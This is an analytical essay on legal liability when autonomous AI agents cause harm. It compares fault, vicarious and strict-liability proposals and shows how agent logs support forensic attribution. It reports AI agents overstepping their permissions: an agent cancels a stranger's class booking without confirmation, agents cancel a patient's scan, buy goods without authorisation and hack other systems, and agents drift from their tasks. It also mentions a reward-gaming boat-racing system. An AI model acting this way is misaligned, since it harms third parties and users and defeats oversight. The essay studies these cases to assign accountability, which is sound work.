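The fitness-class case has much the same result if the user asked to move up the list before the agent cancelled. The user had set a goal, and removing the person at the top was a direct means of reaching it. The agent had access to the user's account but no permission to touch a stranger's booking, and it cancelled that booking without asking first, though it could not reverse the cancellation. That points to collaborative planning and a missing confirmation step, so the companies behind the agent would be the main candidates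 to pay damages. If the agent cancelled before that request, to see what the system allowed, a court would have to decide whether the test served the user's goal of getting into a class or a new aim of the agent's own.

Yao proposes a standard of care based on these results. Developers would have to provide confirmation steps for high-risk actions, honest signals of uncertainty, periodic checks that the agent is still on task, and tamper-evident logs. Courts could verify these features without judging the model itself. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against actual judgments, and that users may stop reading confirmation requests if they see too many.

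### Reading human fault from the system

*Operational Agency* takes the opposite approach to the agent's behaviour from Yao, who uses the log to find where the agent left the task. It treats features of the system as evidence of what the people behind it intended, knew and neglected, so that a court has something to examine for each element of human fault.

The rewards a developer set for the system are evidence of the developer's intent. A reward for getting around copyright protection would suggest that the developer meant to infringe, and a reward for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence. The system's ability to predict a harm is evidence that the developer could have foreseen it. If the agent's records show that it flagged a cancellation as likely to harm another patient, the developer would have difficulty arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.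 The system's safeguards are evidence of how much care the developer took.

The paper applies this to an October 2023 accident involving a driverless Cruise taxi. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the taxi's path. The taxi hit the pedestrian, and its software misclassified the event as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the trapped person about 20 feet. Although nobody at Cruise chose that manoeuvre on the day, the company had designed the taxi's response to collisions, and public documents from Waymo and Mobileye described systems that would stop instead. The "choice" to pull over can therefore be analysed as an ordinary design defect.

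The method works well for Cruise because the link between the design and the manoeuvre was clear. The evidence of intent is weaker for a language-model agent. The boat-racing system did what its reward encouraged rather than what its developers wanted, so the reward is better evidence of their mistake than of their purpose. A general-purpose agent's behaviour is even less closely tied to its training rewards, and possibly none of those rewards concerned appointments.

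The paper suggests that a developer should answer for risks reflected in the training data. But language models learn from text about almost every kind of harm, and if all of it counted as evidence of what the developer could foresee, almost any harm would be foreseeable. The paper leaves courts to decide how far this responsibility should extend.

The proposal still requires fault. If no reasonable developer could have predicted the behaviour, nothing in the system's records pointed to it and the safeguards were sound, nobody is liable. The authors regard this as necessary protection for careful developers, but for the victim it leaves Matthias's gap open. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, their companion article, goes further by proposing to replace the inquiry into causation with strict or no-fault schemes where nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's.

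### The case for ordinary vicarious liability

A simpler answer is to treat the deployer like an employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is liable for errors in summaries written by people it hires, and it is bound by contracts its representatives sign.

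Schneier's main argument is that if companies are liable for the actions of their human staff but not of their software, they have an incentive to reduce their liability by replacing people with AI. If a receptionist at the scheduling company had cancelled the woman's scan to please a customer, the woman could probably have claimed from the company without showing that it had managed the receptionist badly. If an AI agent does the same thing, she has to prove that the company was careless or the agent defective. The company's decision to automate the job seems a poor reason to leave her worse off.

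The cost to companies could be high. Schneier cites tests in which Google's AI summaries contained mistakes about 10 per cent of the time. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so if every search produced a summary, about 16,000 summaries a second would be wrong. Schneier accepts that most errors are harmless, but even a very small share of them would generate many claims. Schneier thinks it would be a good outcome if liability forced Google to make such errors extremely rare.

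Existing doctrine does not quite reach this result, because vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another person committed, and software owes no duties and commits no wrongs. A court or legislature would have to treat the agent's act as if a human employee had done it. This would be easy for the cancelled scan, because a receptionist who cancelled one patient's scan to help another would obviously be at fault. It would be harder for an agent that missed a faint tumour on a scan, because the court would have to decide how well a human radiologist would have read it.

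The employment comparison also fits some users badly. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class is a consumer with a subscription, and holding him liable for everything the agent does would treat him as the employer of a worker whose methods he could neither choose nor see. Yao's comparison with an independent contractor suits him better. The employment comparison is more convincing for the scheduling company, which selects the agent, sets its permissions and sells its services. A company that runs an agent as part of its business also profits from the work and can insure against mistakes.

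### Why a company usually pays, and what the label changes

Although these theories disagree about what an autonomous choice is, most of them would make a company pay. The agent has no money and cannot be a defendant. The user often has little money and rarely controls how the agent carries out a task. Companies decide what an agent can do, profit from it and are better able to buy insurance. For the woman with the cancelled scan, the theories differ mainly in which company would pay and what she would have to prove.

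| Approach | Who would probably pay | What the woman would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Negligence, a defect or another recognised wrong |
| Yao, unauthorised means to the user's goal | Developer or deployer; user if he approved the means | That the agent lacked suitable limits or a confirmation step |
| Yao, autonomous drift | Developer | That the design let the agent abandon its task unchecked |
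| Operational agency | Whichever company or person was at fault | Fault, using the system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence |
| Vicarious liability | Deployer | That the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it |

If the scheduling company is insolvent, she needs a legal theory that makes the developer liable. If the developer is abroad, she may prefer one that makes the scheduling company pay for the agent's acts. The label also affects the man who gave the instruction. He may have to contribute if a court finds that he approved the means, but under Yao's framework he owes nothing if the agent drifted.

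These approaches differ most if everyone was careful. Suppose the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, the scheduling company had supervised it and the man had worded his request well, but the agent still cancelled her scan in a way no one could have foreseen. Under operational agency, she would receive nothing. AB 316 would stop the companies from blaming the agent but would not give her a claim. Only vicarious liability would clearly compensate her, because it does not depend on the scheduling company being at fault.

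The label may also determine which insurer pays. Yao suggests that product liability insurance would cover harm from an agent acting like a contractor and professional liability insurance would cover bad advice, while autonomous drift might need a special addition to the policy. A developer without that addition would have a financial reason to argue that its agent had stayed on task but chosen a bad way to do it, and its insurer would have one to argue that the agent had drifted.

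## Strict liability proposals that aim to avoid the diagnosis

Vicarious liability would compensate the woman with the cancelled scan even if everyone had been careful, but only if a court treated software like an employee. Several legislators and campaigners want a more direct rule that makes a company pay for harm its AI system causes. A claimant would not have to show that anyone was careless or, under most of these proposals, that the product was defective. In principle, she would not have to prove whether a defect, misuse or an autonomous choice caused the harm.

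None of the proposals is law. They cover very different harms, and in most of them a definition or an exception requires part of the diagnosis they aim to avoid. The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents, which often comes up in the same debate, depends on fault.

### The ARCH Act and catastrophic harm

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the model product liability bill for the states, published a stricter companion bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). It classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. Common-law courts already use this category for activities such as blasting, where whoever sets off the explosives is liable for the damage however careful they were.

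The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Only frontier developers pay, meaning companies that have carried out a training run above a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, and that develop, maintain or control a model capable of catastrophic harm.

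Suppose a power company tells an AI agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent shuts down a server that controls part of the grid. Half a state loses electricity for two days. Under the ARCH Act, a factory that lost its stock could claim from the model's developer without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The developer could not argue in defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It also could not rely on the power company's careless instruction, because the bill has no exception for misuse. The Act exempts deployers, users, cloud providers and universities, so the power company would owe nothing under it, but could still be liable in ordinary negligence.

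In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill for legislators, the Future of Life Institute mainly argues that proving negligence or defect is "an impossible burden" when the relevant design and safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. It also compares frontier AI with blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, which all stay dangerous even with safeguards.

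The comparison with blasting is only partly convincing. When a blast cracks a neighbor's wall, the cause is seldom in doubt, so removing the need to prove fault leaves the parties little to dispute. After a blackout, the developer may say that an engineer shut down the server, that an intruder did it, or that the agent was running on another company's model. Even without having to prove fault, the factory would still have to prove that this developer's model caused the blackout.

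The thresholds create a further problem of proof. The woman with the cancelled scan could recover under the ARCH Act only if models from the same developer had substantially injured at least 500 people within 12 months. If the injuries came from separate incidents, somebody would have to show that the models caused enough of them to reach the threshold. A court may therefore have to establish causation in hundreds of cases, even though the bill does not require it to determine why the model acted in any of them. A developer facing 510 alleged injuries would have a strong reason to dispute 11 of them, because success would defeat every claim under the Act that relied on that threshold.

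The institute's own example of a catastrophe involves deliberate misuse, with a model helping someone develop a biological weapon. The victims would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model's help, or at least that the help contributed enough to count legally as a cause. That could be difficult if the attacker already had a textbook containing the same instructions. The developer might also argue that the attacker's decision was a superseding cause. The ARCH Act rules out blaming the model but does not mention blaming a criminal who used it.

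### Unintended actions against third parties

Two proposals in Congress start from smaller harms. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are preparing the SAFE AI Act, a wide-ranging bill on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The three released an outline on 19 November. In a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, and Jacobs described the proposal as a floor on which states could build stronger protections.

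A rule for unintended actions seems to fit the cancelled scan well, because the woman was a third party and nobody appears to have wanted her removed from the list. But a court would have to know whose intention counts. If only the developer's counts, almost every harmful action is unintended, including one that a user obtained by deceiving the model. If the user's counts as well, the developer escapes liability when the user intended the harm, and the court still has to separate misuse from autonomous choice.

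The man who told his agent to do "whatever it takes" falls between these cases. He intended to get an earlier appointment and may not have thought about how. If "unintended" means that nobody specifically wanted the harmful step, the developer is liable. If it excludes steps that a user should have expected, the developer can argue that anyone who says "whatever it takes" accepts that other patients may lose their places. The evidence would be much the same as in a negligence claim against the man.

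The burden of proof also matters. If the woman has to show that the cancellation was unintended, she needs the messages of a man she has never met. She can leave it to the developer to produce them if the developer has to show that the cancellation was intended.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released another proposal on 7 October. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reported that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, wrote that it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents.

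Dropping the reasonable care standard would spare the woman the arguments about testing and precautions that dominate a negligence claim, but she would still have to prove that the developer's agent cancelled her appointment and that the delay made her ill. The scheduling company's liability would depend on how the final text treats agents that one company builds on another's model, since both companies might count as the developer.

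In 2025, Rhode Island considered a more detailed version of the same idea, Senate Bill 358, which did not become law. The bill would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal if a human did it. This liability would have applied where the user had not intended the conduct and could not reasonably have anticipated it.

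S 358 targeted the responsibility gap fairly exactly, because it was meant to cover harm for which no human would otherwise be liable. For the same reason, it would have required most of the diagnosis. A court would have had to decide what the model did, how the law would judge a person who did it, and whether the user could have foreseen it. It could have ignored only whether the developer was careless and how the model worked internally. As with vicarious liability, the comparison with a human would be hardest for tasks that no human does, such as coordinating a thousand agents at once.

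These proposals focus on third parties, so they may do little for users. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of his money on eggs. He had logged the agent into his grocery account but had not authorised the purchase, and OpenAI had built in a safeguard that should have stopped it. A rule that covered only third parties would leave him to rely on contract law. Such a rule leaves out users because they can choose the product, limit its access and read the warnings, none of which the woman on the waiting list could do.

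### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to AI agents. The obstacle is that the law requires intent. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge over the attacks of summer 2026 under current law.

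Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks knowledge may now be easier to prove. The first company whose agents broke into someone else's system could say it did not know they could do this. After several such incidents, Kajunju told Johnson, companies "can't say that anymore". This argument is more persuasive for a general risk than for a particular attack, because a company may know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that one of them has broken into a particular hospital's network.

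The senators' bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would reduce the need to determine whether harm came from a defect, misuse or autonomous choice. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators of an agent would face civil and criminal liability for recklessness. Developers would face both if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

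Hawley had described the bill as a rule against reckless design. The reported test for developers is easier to meet than recklessness, because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms. It still requires fault, but not intent. Since the risk is now hard to deny, a trial would probably focus on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

Accounts differ on whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported only that they had announced plans to do so.

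At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm went further in one respect by recommending, according to LaCasse, strict liability for both developers and deployers when a cyberattack by an AI agent leads to serious physical injury or death. For other losses, he suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law. The woman whose scan was cancelled could benefit from the first suggestion if a court regarded the cancellation as a cyberattack. That would depend on whether the agent had permission to use the clinic's system in that way, which is unclear because the system accepted the command.

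### Strict liability for high-risk AI in Europe

Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, proposed the European version of the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. He argued that the EU should replace the AI Liability Directive, which kept the requirement to prove fault, with strict liability for high-risk AI systems. Each system would have a single operator, the party best placed to control the risk, who would be liable to the victim. The victim would not have to work out which company in the supply chain had failed.

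Under such a rule, a patient harmed by a high-risk medical AI system would have to prove her injury and its link to the system, but not a defect or fault. The woman in Germany whose agent deleted her photographs would probably not benefit, because a home agent that tidies files is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The classification also brings back the question of misuse, because the EU's AI Act largely defines high-risk systems by their intended purpose. If a clinic used a general office agent to decide which patients needed urgent scans, the agent's developer would say it had never intended that use. A court would then have to decide whether the agent was high-risk at all, or whether the clinic had made it high-risk and should be liable as the operator.

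The study has no legal force, and the Commission has not taken up its proposal.

| Proposal | Who pays, and for what | What the claimant need not prove | What still needs proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers, for catastrophic harm | Negligence, defect or absence of human control | That the model caused the harm, and that the total passes a threshold | Model bill |
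| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for unintended actions against third parties | Carelessness, if liability is strict | The action, the harm and perhaps the lack of intention | Draft |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm by their agents | Lack of reasonable care | That the agent caused the harm | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy | Operators and developers, for hacking by agents | That the developer intended the hack | Recklessness (operators) or missing safeguards and a risk they should have known about (developers) | Not enacted |
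| Rhode Island S 358 | Developers, for harm to non-users | The developer's carelessness | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human, which the user neither intended nor could have anticipated | Did not pass |
| European Parliament study | One operator, for harm by high-risk AI | Fault or defect | That the system was high-risk and caused the harm | Recommendation |

### The economic case

The simplest argument for strict liability is that the party that controls a risk should pay for all of it. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprinted essay, says the rule would move the risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue. Axios adds that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for dangers before release. Negligence rules also do this to some extent, so the case for strict liability depends on what they leave out.

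Negligence law's main omission is how much of an activity a company does. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a careful company pays for its precautions but not for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how much to do.

Let *v* be the value of one more task for an agent, *c* the cost of taking proper care over it, and *h* the harm to be expected even with proper care. Society gains from the task only if

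v > c + h

Under negligence, a careful company goes ahead whenever *v* > *c*, because somebody else bears *h*. Under strict liability it also pays *h*, so its decision matches society's.

The scheduling agent from the discussion of negligence shows the difference. An approval step costs $50,000 a year and still leaves patients with $40,000 of expected harm. Suppose the rescheduling feature is worth $75,000 a year to customers and the company can charge them all of it. Under negligence, the company installs the approval step and makes $25,000, while patients lose $40,000. Society is $15,000 worse off, although nobody has been careless. Under strict liability, the company would also have to pay for the patients' harm and would lose $15,000 a year, so it would drop the feature or look for a safer version. A court applying the negligence test could not easily reach this result, because courts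 ask how the company ran the feature and rarely whether the feature should exist.

This argument matters especially for AI agents because they are so easy to copy. A clinic that wants twice as many receptionists has to hire them, but a company can double its agents' workload within an afternoon. Even a very small *h* can then add up to many injuries without anyone acting carelessly.

Strict liability may also encourage companies to learn more about their products. Under negligence, a test that reveals a danger can become evidence against a developer that releases the model anyway. A commenter on the online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that this may lead companies not to look for dangers. If the developer must pay for harm regardless of what it knew, ignorance no longer protects it, and testing can only reduce its costs. Negligence law partly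 addresses this problem, since a court can find a company careless for failing to test. But the court must know which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and there is little settled practice for the newest agents.

One weakness of the economic case is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their products. If an agent finds a cure or prevents an accident, much of the value goes to people who never pay the developer. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back products that would do more good than harm. This problem did not arise in the calculation for the scheduling agent, where it was assumed that the company could charge customers everything the feature was worth. The objection is weaker against the ARCH Act, which covers only catastrophes, than against a rule that makes developers pay for every wrong answer.

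Strict liability also depends on courts judging causation correctly, because a company that pays for harm it did not cause has the wrong incentives too.

### Harm that a user could prevent more cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the opposing economic argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposing that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For AI, that may be the developer, the deployer or the user, depending on the accident. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that the costs fall on those who are responsible and best able to prevent the harm, which also leaves open which of the three should pay.

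Suppose an agent's mistakes cause $10 of expected harm to third parties per user each year. The user could prevent this harm by checking a weekly list of planned actions, at a cost of $2 in time. The developer could prevent it with better training, at a cost of $8 per user. If the developer pays for all the harm, the user has no financial reason to check the list. The developer will then spend $8 to avoid paying $10, so prevention costs society $6 more per user than if the user had checked the list.

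A developer can often get the cheaper precaution taken anyway. Because it controls the interface, it can refuse to let the agent act until the user has confirmed the list, and it can charge more to users who want to switch that check off. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to find out who can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if that is someone else. A company with records of millions of tasks can work this out better than a judge with one case.

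This reply is weaker when the user deliberately gets around the developer's controls. The man who posed as the clinic's administrator could have prevented the harm simply by not lying. If only the developer pays, the man loses nothing unless someone sues him separately. Every strict liability bill therefore has to either include an exception for misuse, which brings back the diagnosis, or make developers pay for harm from even deliberate misuse. The ARCH Act has no such exception. Its drafters can reply that the criminal could never pay for a catastrophe, so an exception would mostly leave the victims without compensation.

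Another proposal, from the forum post, would make whoever deploys the model liable as if they had performed its actions themselves. If a crime or tort requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI system had it. This makes the diagnosis harder than under any of the bills, because the case would depend largely on the model's purpose. Several commenters objected to applying this rule to criminal law. For comparison, a farmer whose stray animal damages a neighbour's crops has to pay for the damage but is not prosecuted for trespass.

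### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. After that, the developer can't monitor the model's use, require an approval step, update it or withdraw it, and other people can train the safeguards out. The argument that the developer controls the risk is therefore much weaker after release, and the reply about cheaper precautions fails altogether.

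Under the ARCH Act, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, for five years. Critics can argue that this amounts to a ban, because a company that earns nothing from a free model would be liable for such harm caused by any of its millions of users. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open-weight models. 葉 reports that they credited such models with strengthening defence and increasing transparency. The letter was about prohibition, but the same benefits would be lost if liability led developers to keep their weights private.

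Supporters can reply that the developer controls the most important decision, whether to publish the model. Nobody can undo publication, so the incentive has to apply beforehand. This reply is strong for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but weak for one whose main danger is that someone might carelessly connect it to a power grid. LawAI's recommendations fit the first case because they would require developers to test for capabilities that people could misuse and to build safeguards that are hard to remove.

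The word "foreseeable" reintroduces much of what strict liability was supposed to avoid. Suppose a group takes an open model, removes its safeguards, trains it on stolen data about electrical equipment and uses it to cause a blackout. The original developer would argue that no one could have foreseen this combination. The victims would say that people remove safeguards from open models all the time. As in negligence, the court would have to choose between a broad and a narrow description of the harm. The clause also puts developers that test at a disadvantage again, because a developer will find it harder to call a danger unforeseeable after testing for it.

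The wording may even favour open models over closed ones. The bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, foreseeable or not, and has no five-year limit. If the open-weight clause replaces that rule, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing its weights, which is presumably not what the institute wanted. If the clause only adds to the rule, its limits have very little effect. A state that adopts the bill would need to clarify which reading applies.

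The forum post's rule would instead hold whoever runs the model liable. If Google ran Kimi, a Chinese open model, on its own hardware, Google would pay for any harm the model caused. This suits large companies, which can test a model before they run it, but works badly for private individuals, who usually lack both the skill to test a model and the money to compensate a victim. It would also give the original developer no reason to care what happens after the model is published.

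### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Strict liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A developer with $100 billion in assets would go bankrupt if it owed more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would reject a $200 million safeguard that removed the whole danger, even though the safeguard would be worth far more than it cost. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Dean Ball raised the same problem about liability in general.

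Companies could make the problem worse by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, and commenters on the forum post expected individuals to do the same. The ARCH Act partly addresses this by defining a frontier developer to include any company or person that controls the developer through day-to-day authority over how it trains or releases models. Passive investors are exempt, so a group that separated its money from its management carefully enough might still limit its losses.

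Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when defendants may be unable to pay. Drivers must have it because many could not pay for a serious crash, and one commenter suggested the same for AI companies. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones. It could set a premium without knowing why a model acted as it did, but it would need to know how often harm occurs and how large it is. Car insurers have data on millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by AI. The institute's own summary says that frontier AI could fail on a scale no insurer can absorb. That supports the claim that the activity is abnormally dangerous, but it also suggests that a strict liability judgment might go largely unpaid.

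One way around this is a shared fund like the one for nuclear accidents. Under the US Price–Anderson Act, operators of nuclear plants carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and the law caps their total liability. A similar fund for AI could pay victims more reliably, but it would also make developers share the cost of a competitor's failure, which would weaken their incentive to be safer than their competitors. Haykel considers no-fault compensation funds as a general alternative to liability. These would also help people whose losses are too small to take to court, such as the reporter in the egg example, although someone would still have to confirm that an AI system had caused the loss.

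Gabriel Weil suggested a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss, in smaller cases that could easily have ended in disaster. A developer would then pay for a catastrophic risk while it still had the money. But this would require a more thorough diagnosis than any of the bills would. If an agent broke into one clinic's booking system, the court would have to estimate how likely the same fault was to shut down a hospital network. It could hardly do that without some idea of why the agent broke in.

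### Who repays whom

Strict liability can delay the argument about causes until after the victim has received compensation. Under the ARCH Act, every frontier developer that contributed to the model is liable for the whole sum. The factory that lost its stock in the blackout could claim the full amount from the company with the most money. That company could then seek contributions from the others in proportion to each one's share in causing the harm.

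Suppose one company trained the original model and a second trained it further to work as an agent. The first pays $2 billion and asks the second to repay half. Under the bill, the court must consider how far each company's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how far each contributed to the agent's setup, and how close each company's actions were to the harm. The first company will say that its model never shut down servers until the second trained it to finish tasks no matter what. The second will say that the original model already ignored warnings. Both may be right, in which case the but-for test does not help, because each company's work was necessary for the blackout. The court then needs to compare the two versions of the model, and the bill sets no default, such as an equal split, for cases where the results are unclear.

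The cause is better diagnosed in this dispute between the companies than in the victim's claim. Both companies have technical staff, access to at least one version of the model and enough money at stake to justify expensive tests. If they can't establish the cause, one of them bears the loss, not the factory. They can also avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance how to share any payment. The ARCH Act voids contracts that make outsiders reimburse a frontier developer, but allows them between frontier developers.

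It is less clear whether the first company could recover anything from the power company that gave the agent its careless instruction. The bill provides for contribution only between developers and voids any promise by the power company to reimburse them. But it preserves liability under other laws, so the developer might try to claim under the state's general contribution rules. If courts allowed this, they would have to examine the instruction, the permissions and the lack of supervision, and the power company could have to pay much of the damages, although the bill was meant to protect deployers. If they refused, the power company would pay only if the victims chose to sue it for negligence, even though it might have been able to prevent the blackout at the lowest cost.

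The AI LEAD Act protects deployers differently, by dismissing most of them from the case when a solvent developer is present. Bertolini's single operator would compensate the victim first and then seek repayment from whichever company was responsible. In each arrangement, the victim's position depends less on why the system acted, but the companies still have to reconstruct what it did, on whose instructions and with which model version.

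## What agent logs can reconstruct

Whichever rule applies, someone usually has to establish what the agent did, who asked for it and what permissions it had. The main evidence is the interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls, approvals and permissions. In the fitness-class case, press accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after its user asked to move up the list. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which saves a time-stamped record of each conversation on the computer where it runs. If the user still has that file, the timestamps should show whether the request or the cancellation came first.

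In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed it on a virtual computer, performed one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They compared successive copies to see which files each action had created or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it stores data.

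### The files an agent leaves behind

Nearly everything was in one hidden folder. The most useful file was the session transcript, which contains the conversation, the agent's commands and their results.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, results, errors and times; sometimes the model's reasoning | Includes material the user may never have seen |
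| Settings file and its backups | Which model the agent used, its permissions, and roughly how these changed | OpenClaw does not directly log which tools were available at a given moment |
| Memory and profile files | What the agent had stored about its user and tasks | The transcript does not show edits the user made outside the agent |
| Schedule and run history | Which tasks ran automatically, when, and with what outcome | The reason for the schedule may be in an older conversation |
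| Runtime logs | When each tool call started and ended | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |

Each tool call has an identifier, which OpenClaw repeats in the result. An investigator could use it to match the gym cancellation with the booking system's reply, and show that the agent had received confirmation that the command worked before it took its next step.

Some of these records also help detect tampering. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index, so the file stays on disk. If a tool call appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. However, OpenClaw soon deletes the runtime logs, and would normally have done so by the time the gym incident became widely known.

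A transcript can contain information the user never saw, and this can affect who is at fault. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer and keeps the reasoning and tool details in the transcript. A developer who finds a warning there still has to show that it reached the user.

### From a timeline to an attribution

Gruber and Hilgert divide an investigation into stages. The investigator first establishes how the agent was set up, what information it had, what it and the user told each other, and what it did. The investigator then interprets these facts to attribute actions to people or to the agent, tracing each important action back through the record to a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning.

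Scheduled actions are fairly easy to tell apart from requested ones because OpenClaw keeps a history of every scheduled run. Suppose the scheduling agent cancelled the woman's scan at 3 a.m. If the time matches a scheduled run and the man had sent no message just before, he did not ask for the cancellation that night. But he may have told the agent a month earlier to check for appointments every night, or the agent may have created the schedule itself after a vaguer request. The investigator has to find out how the schedule began before treating the action as the agent's own.

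OpenClaw's main agent can give part of a task to a temporary helper agent, whose transcript labels the main agent's instructions as messages from a "user". An investigator who read only that transcript might blame the human user for an instruction they never gave. Other records link the helper to the main agent, so an investigator who knows about the labelling can correct the mistake.

Gruber and Hilgert place each action on a scale: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. If the gym user asked to move up the list before the agent cancelled, the agent derived the cancellation from his instruction. If the agent cancelled first, to test the booking system, the action was closer to one it started on its own.

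The cause of some actions cannot be determined even when the files are intact. OpenClaw does not store the full text the model received before each decision. That text draws on memory files and settings that may have changed since, and in long conversations the software replaces older messages with a summary. The model's reasoning may also be missing or shortened, because the model's provider decides how much to release.

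The same request can also produce different actions. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular chores, so even a complete record of the inputs would not prove that the agent had to act as it did. The settings, stored credentials and folder structure stayed the same from run to run, which makes a log better evidence of what an agent could do than of why it chose a particular action. The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software changes quickly, so an investigator today may find different files.

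These results show that a log can partly answer Yao's four questions about the goal, the chain of steps, the permissions and the missing confirmation. It can usually show whether a person set a goal, and it can show the sequence of tool calls between that goal and the harm. An investigator must judge whether those calls were an ordinary means of reaching the goal. The settings show what the agent could technically do, but no setting on the user's computer could give it the right to cancel a stranger's booking. The log may also show whether the user approved the action, although approvals are not among the main records that Gruber and Hilgert list. An investigator would need evidence from the gym's system to decide whether the action was irreversible or affected someone else.

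### Several agents, several companies

A single OpenClaw installation keeps most of its records in one place, but the record is more scattered when one company's agent delegates work to other companies' agents. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a chain in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's, which then calls company Z's. No person chose that combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know the others took part.

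Srinivasan argues that these handoffs are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. If the woman's scan disappeared because Y's agent misinterpreted an instruction from X's, she would need to know what X's agent sent and what Y's agent received. Each company might hold a complete log of its own agent's activity and still be unable to show where the error arose.

Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, recording which agent acted, which company developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent is in it. Technical standards for both exist or are in development, but no law requires companies to use them together. Srinivasan also suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility.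 This would help claimants with incomplete evidence and give that developer a reason to keep records that could rebut the presumption.

### When the suspects write the record

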